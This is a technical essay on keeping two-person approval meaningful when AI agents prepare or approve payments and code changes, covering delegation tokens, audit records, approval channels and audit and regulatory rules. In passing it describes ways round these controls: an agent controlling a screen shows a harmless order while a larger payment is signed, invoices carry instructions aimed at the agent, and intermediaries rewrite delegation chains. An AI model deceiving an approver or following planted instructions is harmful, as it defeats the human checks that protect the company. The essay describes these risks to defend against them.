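Even a reviewer with the authority to publish other people's work can't publish their own. The software enforces this rule in the code that changes a document's status, so altering the user interface doesn't bypass it. Outside the governed mode, one person can write and publish in a single step.

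Dan could still comply with this rule and profit. He adds his own firm to the list of approved suppliers, Bob publishes the new list after a quick look, the agent prepares a payment from it, and Dan approves the payment. Only Dan handled both the list and the payment. The company therefore needs to keep him from approving such payments as long as his entry is in force, even though Bob accepted it.

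Reviewers also need to know that the agent will run the version they reviewed. *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents that can extend themselves, describes a pattern in which no party both writes a program and runs it, and the approval identifies the program's exact contents. In one example, the agent that builds software can't run it, and the agent that runs it can't alter it. *L3M* also prevents agents from granting themselves permissions, although they may grant permissions to agents they have started. If the company approved an agent's instructions this way, Dan could not have a harmless version reviewed and then substitute another.

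Splitting the work between a building agent and a running agent doesn't restrain Dan if he instructs both. An authorship rule like *ContextNest*'s has the same problem. If Dan has an agent draft the new supplier list and the system records the agent as the author, he can publish the list himself. A check on who changed the agent therefore has to attribute the change to the person who asked for it.

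## What must credentials and records show for the check to work?

To stop Alice or Dan from also performing the other step of a payment, the payment system must get their names from a source it can trust and still have them when somebody tries to approve the payment. The names come with the credentials that the agent presents, and they remain available only as long as the records do. If the credentials or the records omit a person, even a well-chosen rule has no name to compare.

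### Three ways for the agent to log in

An agent can work inside Alice's session, which is her browser's existing logged-in connection to the payment system. It can also log in with its own account, or present a token that names both Alice and the agent. A token is a small data record that a program sends with each request in place of a password. The table shows the names the payment system receives when Alice does one step and has the agent do the other.

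| Arrangement | The agent prepares, Alice approves | Alice prepares, the agent approves | Can a self-approval check fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent uses Alice's session | Alice, then Alice | Alice, then Alice | Yes, but the record hides the agent |
| The agent uses its own account | payments-agent, then Alice | Alice, then payments-agent | No, unless another record links the run to Alice |
| The agent's token names both | payments-agent for Alice, then Alice | Alice, then payments-agent for Alice | Yes, if the check compares the person in the token |

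Sharing a session stops Alice only because the system wrongly identifies the agent as her. *Back to the Future*, a post from NIST, the US standards agency, says that people commonly share their own credentials with agents. It warns that this leaves gaps in accountability, particularly for financial transactions, where a company must be able to prove who acted.

A separate account fixes that problem but removes Alice's name. The user's name can also disappear partway through a task. Surapani and colleagues describe a main agent that gives part of its work to a sub-agent. The sub-agent then calls a tool with a credential that identifies only the software, so the tool can't confirm which user the call is for.

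A token with both names avoids both faults, provided that the check reads the right field.

### How one token can name two parties

OAuth is a widely used standard for letting a program use someone's account without their password. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020) extends it with a way to trade one token for another. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published the extension as a standard, RFC 8693.

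Suppose Alice asks the agent to prepare a payment. The agent sends her token to the company's authorization server and asks for one that the payment system will accept. Alice's token is the "subject token", because it identifies the person for whom the agent is asking. The agent can also send its own token, the "actor token".

If the agent sends only Alice's token, the result is impersonation, and the new token contains only her name, in a field called `sub`, for subject. If the agent sends both, the server can issue a composite token with these two fields:

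```
sub: alice
act: payments-agent
```

In this arrangement, called delegation, the `sub` field names the source of authority and the `act` field names the performer. These are the two names that Type-1 and Type-2 constraints compare. Alice's own token can also include a `may_act` field naming the agent as a party allowed to act for her, which the server can check before allowing the exchange. But the standard doesn't require the server to issue composite tokens, so the company has to configure it to do so.

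The exchange doesn't link the new token to the old one. If Bob cancels the token he gave an agent, a second token derived from it may keep working until it expires, unless the company has built a way to pass on the cancellation. The agent could therefore still hold Bob's authority when Alice asks it to approve something.

Designs also differ in where they put the names. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), an IETF draft that applies existing standards to agents, puts the agent in a field that OAuth already uses for the requesting program. AWS describes a custom pattern for Cognito, its login service, that puts the agent where the other two designs put the user.

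| Design | Where the person appears | Where the agent appears |
|---|---|---|
| Jones | `sub` | `act` |
| Kasselman and colleagues | `sub` | `client_id` |
| AWS, Cognito pattern | `onBehalfOf` | `sub` |
| GitLab | a user number among the token's permissions | the token's owner |

A check that treats `sub` as the person would read "alice" from the first two designs and "payments-agent" from the AWS pattern. Under the AWS pattern, it would let Alice approve a payment that her agent had prepared, even though her name was in the token. An agent acting on its own behalf can also appear in `sub` under the IETF draft. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common structure for the `act` field across several kinds of token and a way to mark each actor's entity type. With such a marker, a payment system could at least refuse to treat a program's name as a person's.

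### The names in the middle of a chain

When one actor passes work to another, the authorization server can nest one `act` field inside another. The outermost actor is making the current request, and the most deeply nested is the earliest. If Alice asks an invoice agent for a payment and that agent passes the work to the payments agent, her name stays in `sub` throughout, so a self-approval check can still identify her.

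The trouble starts when Alice is in the middle. Suppose Bob goes on leave and delegates his approvals to her. She prepares the £9,000 payment under her own name, then has the payments agent approve it with the authority Bob lent her. The agent's token contains:

```
sub: bob
act: payments-agent
     act: alice
```

Under the standard, the recipient of a token must base access decisions only on the token's top-level fields and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only". The payment system may therefore compare Alice, who prepared the payment, only with Bob and the payments agent, and both comparisons pass. The token also lists the earlier actor whose name would reveal the fraud, but the system may not use that name to refuse the approval.

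This is a serious limitation for a history-based check, because it rules out the constraints on intermediate borrowers that Wang and colleagues allowed. The company could still store the nested names for an auditor to review later, but by then the money would be gone. The authorization server could also refuse to issue the token, since the rule applies only to the token's recipient. But the server would need to know who had prepared which payment, which authorization servers don't ordinarily track.

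The rule is reasonable for ordinary access decisions, because the recipient may have no way to tell whether the earlier names are genuine. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the standard permits nested actors but gives no interoperable rules for preserving or validating the path. It proposes six formats for doing so. Some disclose every actor, and others disclose a subset or only the actor. A separation-of-duty check would need full disclosure, since the name left out might be Alice's.

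*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a common login protocol, takes the opposite position from the standard. It lists every delegation in order, with who granted it, who received it, when, and with what permissions. The recipient must confirm that whoever receives one grant makes the next, that permissions never widen, and that the chain satisfies the recipient's policy. The proposal's example of a policy is a maximum chain length. A recipient could also require that nobody in the chain prepared the payment, which would catch Alice.

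Using the whole chain is safe only if no intermediary can rewrite it. Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, built a four-party workflow for healthcare reimbursement and tested it with 15 attacks. It rejected 14, and the exception showed that the system did not check whether authority narrowed as it passed down the chain. In a separate test, an authorised intermediary with the parties' shared key could alter the authority and still produce evidence that passed verification. In the accounts department, an agent in that position could replace Alice's name with Bob's. Each party should therefore sign its own link with a key that no other party holds.

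*HDP* (2026) describes a protocol that records the chain of human delegation in a single token. Parties can add entries to the token but can't remove them, and anyone can verify it without contacting a server. The paper also points out that the older standard has no specific way to bind an authorisation to a human.

### GitLab's composite identity

GitLab runs a working version of the two-name token, which it calls composite identity. When a team turns on a flow for a project, GitLab creates a service account for it in the team's top-level group and adds the account to the project with the Developer role. Suppose Alice, whose user number is 123, then starts the flow:

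1. GitLab issues a token that belongs to the service account and lists `user:123` among its scopes, the field that normally states what a token may be used for.
2. With each request, GitLab checks that the service account and Alice both have access. If Alice has a more powerful role than Developer, the flow still gets only a Developer's rights.
3. While it processes the request, GitLab's software treats Alice as the current user. To decide whose name to put on a comment or other output, developers must call a separate function, which normally returns the service account.
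4. If the flow opens a merge request, GitLab skips that function and records Alice as the author, so that its self-approval check works.

The function's result depends on how GitLab has linked the service account to the request. An authentication link means that the service account is making the request, and a request can have only one. A permission-check link means that a person is making the request and has named a service account in it, for example by asking an AI reviewer to look at a merge request. A request can have any number of these, since Alice might ask two AI reviewers at once. When the link is a permission-check link, GitLab attributes the action to Alice because she assigned the reviewer.

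Since version 19.3, GitLab's audit events have followed the same distinction. With an authentication link, the event's author is the service account, and its display name includes "on behalf of" Alice. Three more fields, `human_author_id`, `human_author_name` and `human_author_username`, identify her. Software that checks for separation of duty should use the numeric `human_author_id`, because GitLab cuts the display name off at 255 characters. With a permission-check link, the author is Alice and the three `human_author` fields are absent.

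An absent field may therefore mean either that a person acted directly, in which case the check should compare the event's author, or that an agent ran on a schedule without anyone making the request. The check has to look up whether the author is a person or a service account before it relies on the name.

Composite identity doesn't cover scheduled runs or GitLab's Agentic Chat in the web interface and code editors, so a team can't count on the extra fields to show an agent's part in work done through chat. If the chat acts through Alice's own login, it belongs in the first row of the table of arrangements.

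GitLab's logs are also scattered. A field called `meta.scoped_user` in the API logs identifies the person behind each composite request, while a separate audit event records the request's method and path. That event covers only one of GitLab's two APIs and omits Git operations such as copying a repository. The record of who started each session is deleted after a retention period. An investigator can combine these records after an incident, but an approval check must finish quickly, perhaps weeks after the agent did its work, so the names it needs should be stored with the task itself.

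### Recording the names and comparing them

The record for each step needs the performer *p*(s), the source of authority *a*(s) and a set of instructing parties, *I*(s). The first two come from the credential. If an agent performs the step, *I*(s) contains the person whose request started the run and everyone in *E*(s), the people who wrote the agent's instructions and settings. If a person performs the step, *I*(s) is empty because that person decides for themselves, as Bob does when Alice asks him to look at her payment.

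The check then works as follows:

1. When anyone attempts a step, read *p*(s) and *a*(s) from the verified credential, and get *I*(s) from the software that runs the agent.
2. Replace each account name with the person or program it belongs to. If that is impossible, hold the step.
3. Combine the names into one set, *N*(s) = {*p*(s), *a*(s)} ∪ *I*(s).
4. If the step is preparing, store the set with the payment. If somebody later edits the payment, add the names behind the edit and cancel any approval.
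5. If the step is approving, let it through only if *N*(prepare) ∩ *N*(approve) = ∅.

Here is the check applied to two payments. Dan wrote part of the agent's standing instructions, and the agent still holds a delegation from Bob.

| Entry | Payment | Step | Performer | Source of authority | Instructing parties | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 118 | Prepare | payments-agent | Alice | Alice, Dan | stored |
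| 2 | 118 | Approve | Alice | Alice | none | refused: Alice |
| 3 | 118 | Approve | Dan | Dan | none | refused: Dan |
| 4 | 118 | Approve | Bob | Bob | none | approved |
| 5 | 119 | Prepare | Alice | Alice | none | stored |
| 6 | 119 | Approve | payments-agent | payments-agent | Alice, Dan | refused: Alice |
| 7 | 119 | Approve | payments-agent | Bob | Alice, Dan | refused: Alice |
| 8 | 119 | Approve | Bob | Bob | none | approved |

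A Type-2 constraint would have allowed entries 3, 6 and 7, because the overlapping name appears only among the instructing parties on one side. In entry 3, Dan tries to approve a payment that his own instruction may have redirected. In entry 6, Alice uses the agent's standing permissions, and in entry 7 she uses Bob's leftover delegation.

The model must not supply the names of instructing parties, because it might be mistaken or repeat something Alice typed. In Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a design from the internet company Cloudflare, a separate service issues a credential for each task, stating which agent is acting, for whom and on what. The software around the model holds the key, and the components that enforce the rules produce the activity log. Each log entry identifies the person who started the task, the current actor and the task template. Given a history of who edited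 each template, the company can then work out who wrote the instructions. Kasselman and colleagues likewise forbid giving the model access to the agent's credentials.

Records must also keep the names when one agent reports to another. *SARC* (2026), a governance framework for agents, requires the coordinating agent's log to include the full attribution of each agent working under it. A summary that reads "the agent decided X" does not show whether the decision was delegated or autonomous.

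The check is harder to apply when several people share an agent. Suppose Alice asks the agent in a team chat to pay a supplier, and Bob replies that it should use a different bank account. Both shaped the payment, so both belong in *I*(prepare), and a third colleague has to approve it. But a composite token has room for only one `sub`, and *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper prepared for the OpenID Foundation, found in October 2025 that no popular protocol supported shared agents. Silverlock still considers shared agents an open problem in 2026, and limits the Cloudflare design to tasks with a single source of authority fixed at the start. The company would have to take the second name from the chat records.

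Text inside documents can shape a step too. If Bob uploads an invoice that contains an instruction to the agent, his name appears nowhere in the log. A company could add to the log everyone who supplied a document the agent read, but in an accounts department that might soon exclude everybody. It would do better to exclude only the people who supplied documents that affect who gets paid and how much, such as the invoice itself.

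### What the standards bodies are working on

Current standards work covers the performer and the source of authority much better than the parties who instruct the agent. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues sets a minimum for audit records: the agent's verified identifier, the user or system it acts for if there is one, the action, the decision, the time, and an identifier that links related events. This last identifier could link the preparing step to the approving step, but none of these fields identifies who wrote the agent's instructions.

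The IETF's WIMSE working group has adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own version, according to the draft's status page. WIMSE deals with identities for software that runs across several systems. The proposals on actor chains are at an earlier stage. Prasad and colleagues addressed their April version to one IETF working group, and by June had renamed it for the group responsible for OAuth. Until one of these drafts becomes a standard, a company that relies on earlier actors in a chain has to agree on the rules with each of its software suppliers.

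In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) asked how to handle agents that act on someone's behalf, how to bind an agent's identity to a human's when a person must approve an action, and how to trace actions back to human authorisation in a way nobody can later deny (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, 2026). It did not ask about separation of duty, but it did propose tracking where prompts and input data come from, which would help identify who gave an agent its instructions.

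*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. The centre has published a summary of them and is still taking comments, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" is the page's abbreviation for superintelligence). It plans to finish with a practice guide based on example systems in its own laboratories. The guide would at first cover only agents used within companies, including those in accounts departments.

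### Was it Bob or his agent?

Suppose Bob's agent, working in his browser, pressed the button for the approval recorded in log entry 8. The entry has Bob's name and not Alice's, so it looks like an ordinary approval and the check passes.

After Bob logs in, the payment system gives his browser a session identifier, which the browser sends with every later request. The system attributes each request to Bob by looking up that identifier in its list of open sessions. The identifier is the same whether Bob or a program clicks "approve", so the system cannot tell which one did. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* adds that agents that operate the screen directly bypass companies' controls on programming interfaces, including the tokens that would have identified them. Manji had this problem with approvals that agents submitted through his account.

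The payment system could ask Bob to log in again before each approval. A password adds little, because the agent may have it. A passkey is stronger because the secret key stays in an authenticator on Bob's device, which can require his touch or fingerprint before it signs anything. But if his signature only renews the login, the agent can use the renewed session to approve a different payment.

The signature should therefore cover the payment itself. European rules for remote payments already require something similar of payers. The authentication code must be linked to the amount and the payee, the payer must see both, and changing either invalidates the code. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) explains these rules and adapts them to agents. A payment system can link an ordinary passkey's signature to a payment by using a cryptographic hash of the payment's details as the challenge that the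 passkey signs.

Even then, Bob sees the details on a screen that his agent may control. The agent could show him a £90 stationery order while he signs for Alice's £9,000.

**A separate channel.** The payment system could instead send the amount and payee straight to Bob's phone and accept only an approval signed there. *Approve What, Exactly?* argues that the value of a second factor comes from its independence, not the number of factors, so the approval should come from a place the agent can't reach. *I-HITL* (2026), a design for proving human approval, similarly criticizes existing agent standards for calling for human approval without specifying how it gets to the service. A person may then end up giving approval through the platform that runs the agent. In *I-HITL*, the proof is valid only for the exact message the person approved.

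For payments, the separate channel is the better remedy, but it still depends on Bob not forwarding the requests to his agent or giving it control of his phone. The stronger version of *I-HITL* is meant to work even when a person tries to delegate approval to the agent, which ordinary login systems aren't designed to do.

Kasselman and colleagues recommend Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, an OpenID Foundation protocol that can send an approval request to a user's phone. They insist that the authorization server must issue a grant that others can verify, and that a click in the agent's own interface is not enough. They also note that the protocol assumes a program asks for approval at the outset, so it fits poorly when an agent needs approval halfway through a task.

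Another problem for separation of duty is that these protocols normally ask for approval from the user the agent is working for. If Alice's agent tries to approve her payment, the request goes to Alice's phone, and her signature proves that she approved it, when someone else should have. The payment system itself has to choose who receives the request, from people outside *N*(prepare).

*Agent Authenticator* (2026), which proposes passkey-like credentials for agents, has a useful way of recording what Bob contributed. A person first signs a mandate that sets out what the agent may do, which actions need fresh human approval, and when the mandate expires. Every request from the agent then includes two separate markers, one showing whether the agent is acting within its mandate and the other whether a human approved this specific action. If the second marker shows approval, the request also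 includes the approver's own signature over the details.

The markers distinguish Bob's standing instruction to approve whatever looks sound from his decision on a particular payment. If Bob gave only the standing instruction, the log should list his agent as the performer and Bob as the source of authority, and the company can decide whether that is good enough. If Bob signed the particular payment, the log can fairly list him as the performer, even if an agent delivered the message.

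A signature doesn't show that Bob read what he signed, and receiving many requests makes it less likely that he did. NIST compares the risk to attacks in which a thief keeps sending login prompts to someone's phone until they tap "allow" to stop the prompts. Alice could exploit this by having the agent prepare forty small, genuine payments just before the invented one. Silverlock proposes saving human approval for decisions that warrant it and letting everything within an agent's fixed limits proceed. Two-party control limits how far the company can do this, because every payment under the rule needs a second person. The company can cut the other prompts that Bob's agents send him, cap the approvals that one person's requests may generate in a day, and openly exempt payments too small to be worth his attention.

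## What do audit standards, regulators and the law require?

A company that separates duties only for its own protection can exempt small payments or let an agent approve them. Many companies lack that freedom because a security standard calls for the control, or an auditor or regulator expects it. How far they can use an agent then depends on whether the rule specifies two individuals or only separate roles or parties.

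### Two authorised individuals

US federal agencies and many private companies choose their security measures from NIST's catalogue *Security and Privacy Controls* (SP 800-53). Its control AC-3(2) covers dual authorization, also called two-person control, which requires the approval of "two authorized individuals". Each organisation decides which commands or other actions need dual authorization.

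In ordinary English an individual is a human being, and other parts of the catalogue support that reading. The control on least privilege covers users "or processes acting on behalf of users", but the control on dual authorization doesn't include that phrase. When Alice has the agent approve her payment, the agent is a process acting on her behalf, so only one individual is behind the payment. An agent that runs on a schedule is not an individual either.

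NIST suggests rotating the duty among people to make collusion harder. Rotating it among copies of one agent would not help. The catalogue has a separate control for emergencies, an audited override that lets named roles bypass an access rule under conditions the organisation has defined, such as a threat to life or to a critical business function. If Bob is away and a critical payment can't wait, using such an override is more honest than recording the agent as a second person.

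AC-5, the control on separation of duties, is looser. It requires an organisation to document the "duties of individuals requiring separation" and set access permissions to match, but its explanation describes dividing functions among "different individuals or roles". That wording gives some support to a company that makes Alice the preparer and the agent the approver, and argues that it has separated two roles. But the control's stated purpose is to reduce the risk of malicious activity without collusion, and Alice needs nobody's help if the agent approves whatever she submits. NIST adds that violations can span several systems, so organisations should consider all of them together. This matters when Alice prepares a payment in one system and instructs the agent in another.

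The catalogue includes a test of independence for software, but it applies to filters that inspect data before it passes between security domains. One control calls for redundant, independent filters, and NIST defines independence here as a different code base, different supporting libraries and separate processes. Two approving agents built on the same model would probably fail that test, which covers independence of judgement but not of control.

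### Counting the people who agree to a change

For source code, the clearest wording is in SLSA's *Source*, part of an industry standard for protecting software against tampering. At Level 4, the highest, two or more "trusted persons" must agree to any change before it enters a protected branch. A trusted person is a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. The two people can be the uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers.

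Suppose Alice asks Copilot for a change, and Copilot opens the pull request under its own account. If only Bob approves it, the record shows that only one trusted person agreed to the change, because Copilot isn't a trusted person. Alice has to review it too. GitHub doesn't count her approval towards its own requirement, but under SLSA she and Bob could be the two reviewers. GitLab records Alice as the author, so a company using it could argue that she is the uploader and that Bob's review is enough.

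The option of two reviewers also helps with unattended runs. If Dan schedules an agent to rewrite the payment software overnight, two people must review the result, and Dan can be one of them. The company only has to count the people who agreed to the final version, without deciding whose step the agent's was. Changes made during the review also need review, including code that Copilot rewrites at Bob's request.

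SLSA also defines a "trusted robot" as automation that the organisation has authorised for explicitly defined contexts and whose identity and codebase nobody can influence unilaterally. An organisation can permanently exempt such a robot from a policy, including the policy on two-party review. One example is Dependabot, which proposes updates to the outside software a project uses. The exemption lets the robot's own changes in without two-party review, but it doesn't make the robot a reviewer of anyone else's changes.

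The condition on trusted robots may be too narrow for AI agents. Even if Alice can't change an agent's codebase, she might still influence its decisions through an instruction file in her own pull request. A company that relies on the exception should also apply the condition to the agent's instructions and settings.

### Card data and company accounts

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to businesses that handle card data. When such a business manually reviews its own software before release, the reviewers must know secure coding and review techniques and must be individuals other than the author. Management must also approve the result. An agent can't be one of those individuals. But PCI DSS also accepts automated code review, and it requires a different individual only for manual reviews. A company can therefore openly use an AI reviewer as an automated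 tool.

A different PCI DSS requirement, on changes to live systems, calls for documented approval by "authorized parties". That phrase doesn't clearly exclude a program, but it could just as well mean authorised staff. A company that wants a program to give this approval should first ask whoever assesses its compliance.

Section 404 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the management of a listed company to assess its internal control over financial reporting every year, and many larger companies also need an outside auditor's opinion on that control. Securities and Exchange Commission rules require the control to give reasonable assurance that the company spends money only as its management and directors have authorised. The Act has no general rule that two people must approve a payment, and management could conceivably authorise an AI agent to approve payments within set limits.

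Whether that is good enough depends on the company's other controls. Most listed companies assess their controls against a framework from COSO, a body sponsored by five American accounting, auditing and finance associations. Under the 2013 edition, management should segregate incompatible duties or, where that is impractical, choose alternative controls. A small company could thus have an agent check each invoice and a manager review the week's payments afterwards, but it should describe this as an alternative to segregation.

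Under AS 2201, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard on auditing internal control, auditors of listed companies consider whether a control would work if "persons" with the necessary authority and competence carried it out. The standard also covers fully automated controls. An auditor can rely on earlier tests of such a control if the program hasn't changed and the controls over changes to it are sound. This works much better for a program that blocks every payment without a matching invoice than for an approving agent, because a new model or a new line in the agent's instructions can change its decisions, and the models Jing tested often contradicted their own decisions on identical cases.

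The Act, the 2013 COSO framework and AS 2201 predate today's AI agents, and none of them settles whether an agent can be the second approver.

| Rule | Who must take part | Can an agent be the second party? |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, dual authorization | Two authorised individuals | No, on the ordinary reading |
| NIST, separation of duties | Different individuals or roles | Arguable from the wording, but hard to square with the purpose |
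| SLSA, Level 4 | Two trusted persons, who must be human | No, though a robot can have an exception |
| PCI DSS, manual code review | An individual other than the author | No, though automated review is an alternative |
| PCI DSS, changes to live systems | Authorised parties | Unclear |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | No fixed number | Depends on the company's controls as a whole |

### What regulators have told firms about agents

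NIST plans to adapt its catalogue to AI through "overlays", which select and adjust controls for particular kinds of system. In October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed single-agent and multi-agent systems as proposed use cases. The only draft available was an annotated outline for predictive AI. NIST has therefore not yet issued an overlay that could settle how dual authorization applies to agents.

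Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has gone further in addressing agents directly. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, sets expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms that want to develop or deploy agents. According to Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, the regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance, whether the firm built the system or bought it. Firms must show that they understand how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates and which controls it needs, both in normal operation and under stress.

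The guidance also deals with agents that customers send to a firm. Albu reports that firms should work out how to recognise an agent, what consents are in place and what the agent may do. They should also consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs at all, and what liabilities they would take on by doing so. For a business account that needs two signatories, a bank would also have to know whether the same person initiated both instructions.

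None of this settles who may approve Alice's payment inside the company. Neither Albu nor Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports any rule on using an agent as second approver, and the emphasis on senior managers doesn't supply one. PA Consulting's *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far* notes that the British regime for senior managers holds named people accountable without requiring them to perform every activity themselves. That accountability, like Erin's ownership of the agent, doesn't show that two people examined a payment.

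Regulators also use the word "approve" when a person authorises her own agent, which is not two-party control. Business Quarter reports that the regulator, in separate advice to consumers, describes two ways of giving an agent authority: approving each transaction, or letting the agent act within preset limits. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard similarly says an FCA-commissioned review considers a future in which consumers approve what their agents recommend and do. If a customer's agent picks a savings account and she approves the choice, she has decided what to do with her own money, and nothing more is required. Alice is spending the company's money, so her approval of her own agent's work is not enough.

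Payment Expert (2026) reported in March that the regulator would consider whether agentic payments need new or amended regulation. Its usual policy is to apply existing rules to new technology. In a speech quoted by the law firm Burges Salmon, a British financial regulator called relying on a human in the loop for all agent actions "unlikely to be realistic". The speech was about agents that shop and trade, where millions of small decisions may need no reviewer. It is weak support for removing the second person from the few actions for which a company specifically requires two people.

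Legislators can write rules that expressly exclude software. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act does this for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as facial images. An organisation using such a system may not act on an identification until at least two natural persons have separately verified and confirmed it, subject to exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. A natural person is a human being, so an AI agent cannot be one of the two.

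### Who answers for what a program does

Long before AI agents, courts and legislatures had to decide how to treat automated acts, mostly whether a contract made by a program was binding. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly all American states have adopted since 1999, covers "electronic agents", meaning programs that act without an individual's review. Under the Act, two such programs can form a contract even if no human knew about it. The official commentary treats the program as a tool, so it attributes the program's acts to the person who uses it. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also protects contracts made through electronic agents, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

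"Person" in these statutes includes companies. If the agent in accounts orders £9,000 of office furniture, the law can usually treat the order as the company's without choosing between Alice, who asked for it, and the finance systems team, which set the agent up. A separation-of-duty check has to choose between them.

Agency law, which governs people who act for others, leads to a similar result. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, defines an agent as a person and classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so an AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense. Alice is the company's agent, and her acts generally bind it if they fall within the authority it gave her or the authority she appears to outsiders to have, even when she uses a program to carry them out.

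A company can also accept an unauthorised act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. If it keeps furniture that was ordered without authority, it may have to pay as though it had authorised the order from the start. Sandhu's clerk, who takes over the credit for a voucher after lunch, does something similar. But ratification changes only the legal position and doesn't supply a check that nobody made before the order went out.

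The person whose knowledge matters in law may differ from the one the contract binds. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered trades that programs had made on a cryptocurrency exchange at about 250 times the market price after a technical fault. The exchange had cancelled the trades, and one issue was whether the company that profited had known of the other side's mistake. The trades belonged to the company, but the majority looked at what its programmer had known and intended when he wrote the trading program. They limited this approach to deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input, so it doesn't apply straightforwardly to an agent built on a language model. Still, the court looked past the company to an individual because the question required one, much as a check must do in Dan's case.

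### Why one liable company still needs two people

Suppose the agent approves Alice's invented invoice and the bank pays. The company may well have to bear the loss, whether one employee or two were involved, because the instruction came through its own system with valid credentials. Liability law divides a loss among the company, the bank and anyone else affected, usually after the event, and the result often depends only on which organisation acted. Separation of duty is supposed to prevent the payment by requiring a second person inside that organisation to approve it.

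The company can therefore be liable for the steps taken by Alice, Bob and the agent, and still have to show its auditor that two people took part. Conversely, if Alice and Bob both honestly approve a payment to the wrong supplier, the control has worked as designed, but the company still has to try to get its money back.

The two questions can also have different answers for the same click. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, someone can prove in any manner whose act an electronic record was, including by showing how effective a security procedure is. If Bob's agent approves a payment through his login, evidence that the login is secure may well justify treating the approval as Bob's, but it wouldn't show that he had looked at the payment.

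### A legal identity for AI agents

All these rules assume that someone can trace a program's act to whoever should answer for it. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that this will become hard. In its example, a household assistant makes seventeen copies of itself to improve an internet connection and brings in AIs from other companies. Three months later, investigators arrive because the home has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the AIs no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that authorised the connection.

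Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity ties each AI action to a human principal, ideally the people most able to control the AI. "Thick" identity sorts AIs into distinct, lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can reward or punish the right one. They consider thin identity essential but insufficient, because agents make many decisions that no human reviews.

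Their solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a legal entity that AIs run and identifiable humans own. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its acts would have no legal effect without a secure digital certificate. The owners would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other AIs. Any act under the certificate would be traceable to the owners, who could be held responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

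The certificate would help enforce two-party control if Alice had an A-corp she owned approve her payment, because the payment system could look up the owner and refuse. Two A-corps with the same owner would likewise count as one party. But if the company owned the A-corp, the certificate would identify only the company. Alice could also ask an A-corp that Bob owned to approve her payment. The certificate would show Bob's ownership but not Alice's request, so the company would still need a record of who instructed the A-corp.

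Thick identity would give an AI approver something to lose by approving a fraud, as a human approver has but an ordinary agent doesn't. An A-corp would have its own money and computing power, and could lose them in a lawsuit if it wrongly approved Alice's invoice. Arbel and colleagues expect its AI managers to take care to avoid such losses because they need those resources to pursue their goals. An A-corp that had a different owner, and that Alice couldn't instruct or configure, might therefore be a second party with its own reason to refuse her.

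An A-corp might also have a reason to accept a bribe, because it can hold property. Alice could offer it a share of the stolen money, which she can't do with Copilot. The A-corp would then be roughly like a human colleague, a possible accomplice whom she has to persuade and who might report her. It is uncertain whether an A-corp would behave that way. Arbel and colleagues argue that badly organised A-corps would run out of resources in the long run, leaving those with coherent goals and good internal controls. But a company deciding whether to trust an A-corp with next week's payments couldn't wait for that to happen.

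According to the proposal, voluntary adoption is unlikely to be enough, so the scheme would also need new law, including a registry and mandates. Legal personhood wouldn't make an A-corp human. Its approval could perhaps count under a rule that requires an authorised party, but SLSA would have to change its definition of a trusted person before an A-corp could be one of the two reviewers at Level 4.

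## Which attribution rule handles the difficult cases best?

Where the standards don't specify how a separation-of-duty check should treat an agent's step, a company has to decide. The check can compare who performed the two steps, where the authority for each came from, or whose instructions shaped each one. No published study appears to have tested these options against each other on AI agents, so the four rules below and the verdicts on them are original analysis.

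Let *D*(s) be the people who directed step s: the instructing parties *I*(s) if an agent performs it, or just the person who performs it by hand.

- The performer rule requires different people or programs to carry out the steps: *p*(prepare) ≠ *p*(approve).
- The source rule requires the steps to use different people's authority: *a*(prepare) ≠ *a*(approve). This is the Type-1 constraint of Wang and colleagues.
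- The instruction rule requires that nobody directed both steps: *D*(prepare) ∩ *D*(approve) = ∅.
- The combined rule requires all three conditions to hold.

A rule that lists everyone behind each step and refuses any overlap between the lists is slightly stricter than the combined rule. The two rules give different results only when a step uses authority borrowed from someone who did not direct it.

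### The rules on five difficult cases

Alice and Bob may each prepare or approve payments, and Dan wrote the standing instructions for the agent they share. Unless the table shows otherwise, an agent uses the role of the person who set it to work and passes that role to any sub-agent. In a collapse, one person could decide both steps without anyone else examining the payment. Two of the cases also have a harmless version.

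| Case | Performer rule | Source rule | Instruction rule | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice has the agent prepare a payment, Bob tells it to use a different bank account, and Bob approves | misses collapse | misses collapse | blocks collapse | blocks collapse |
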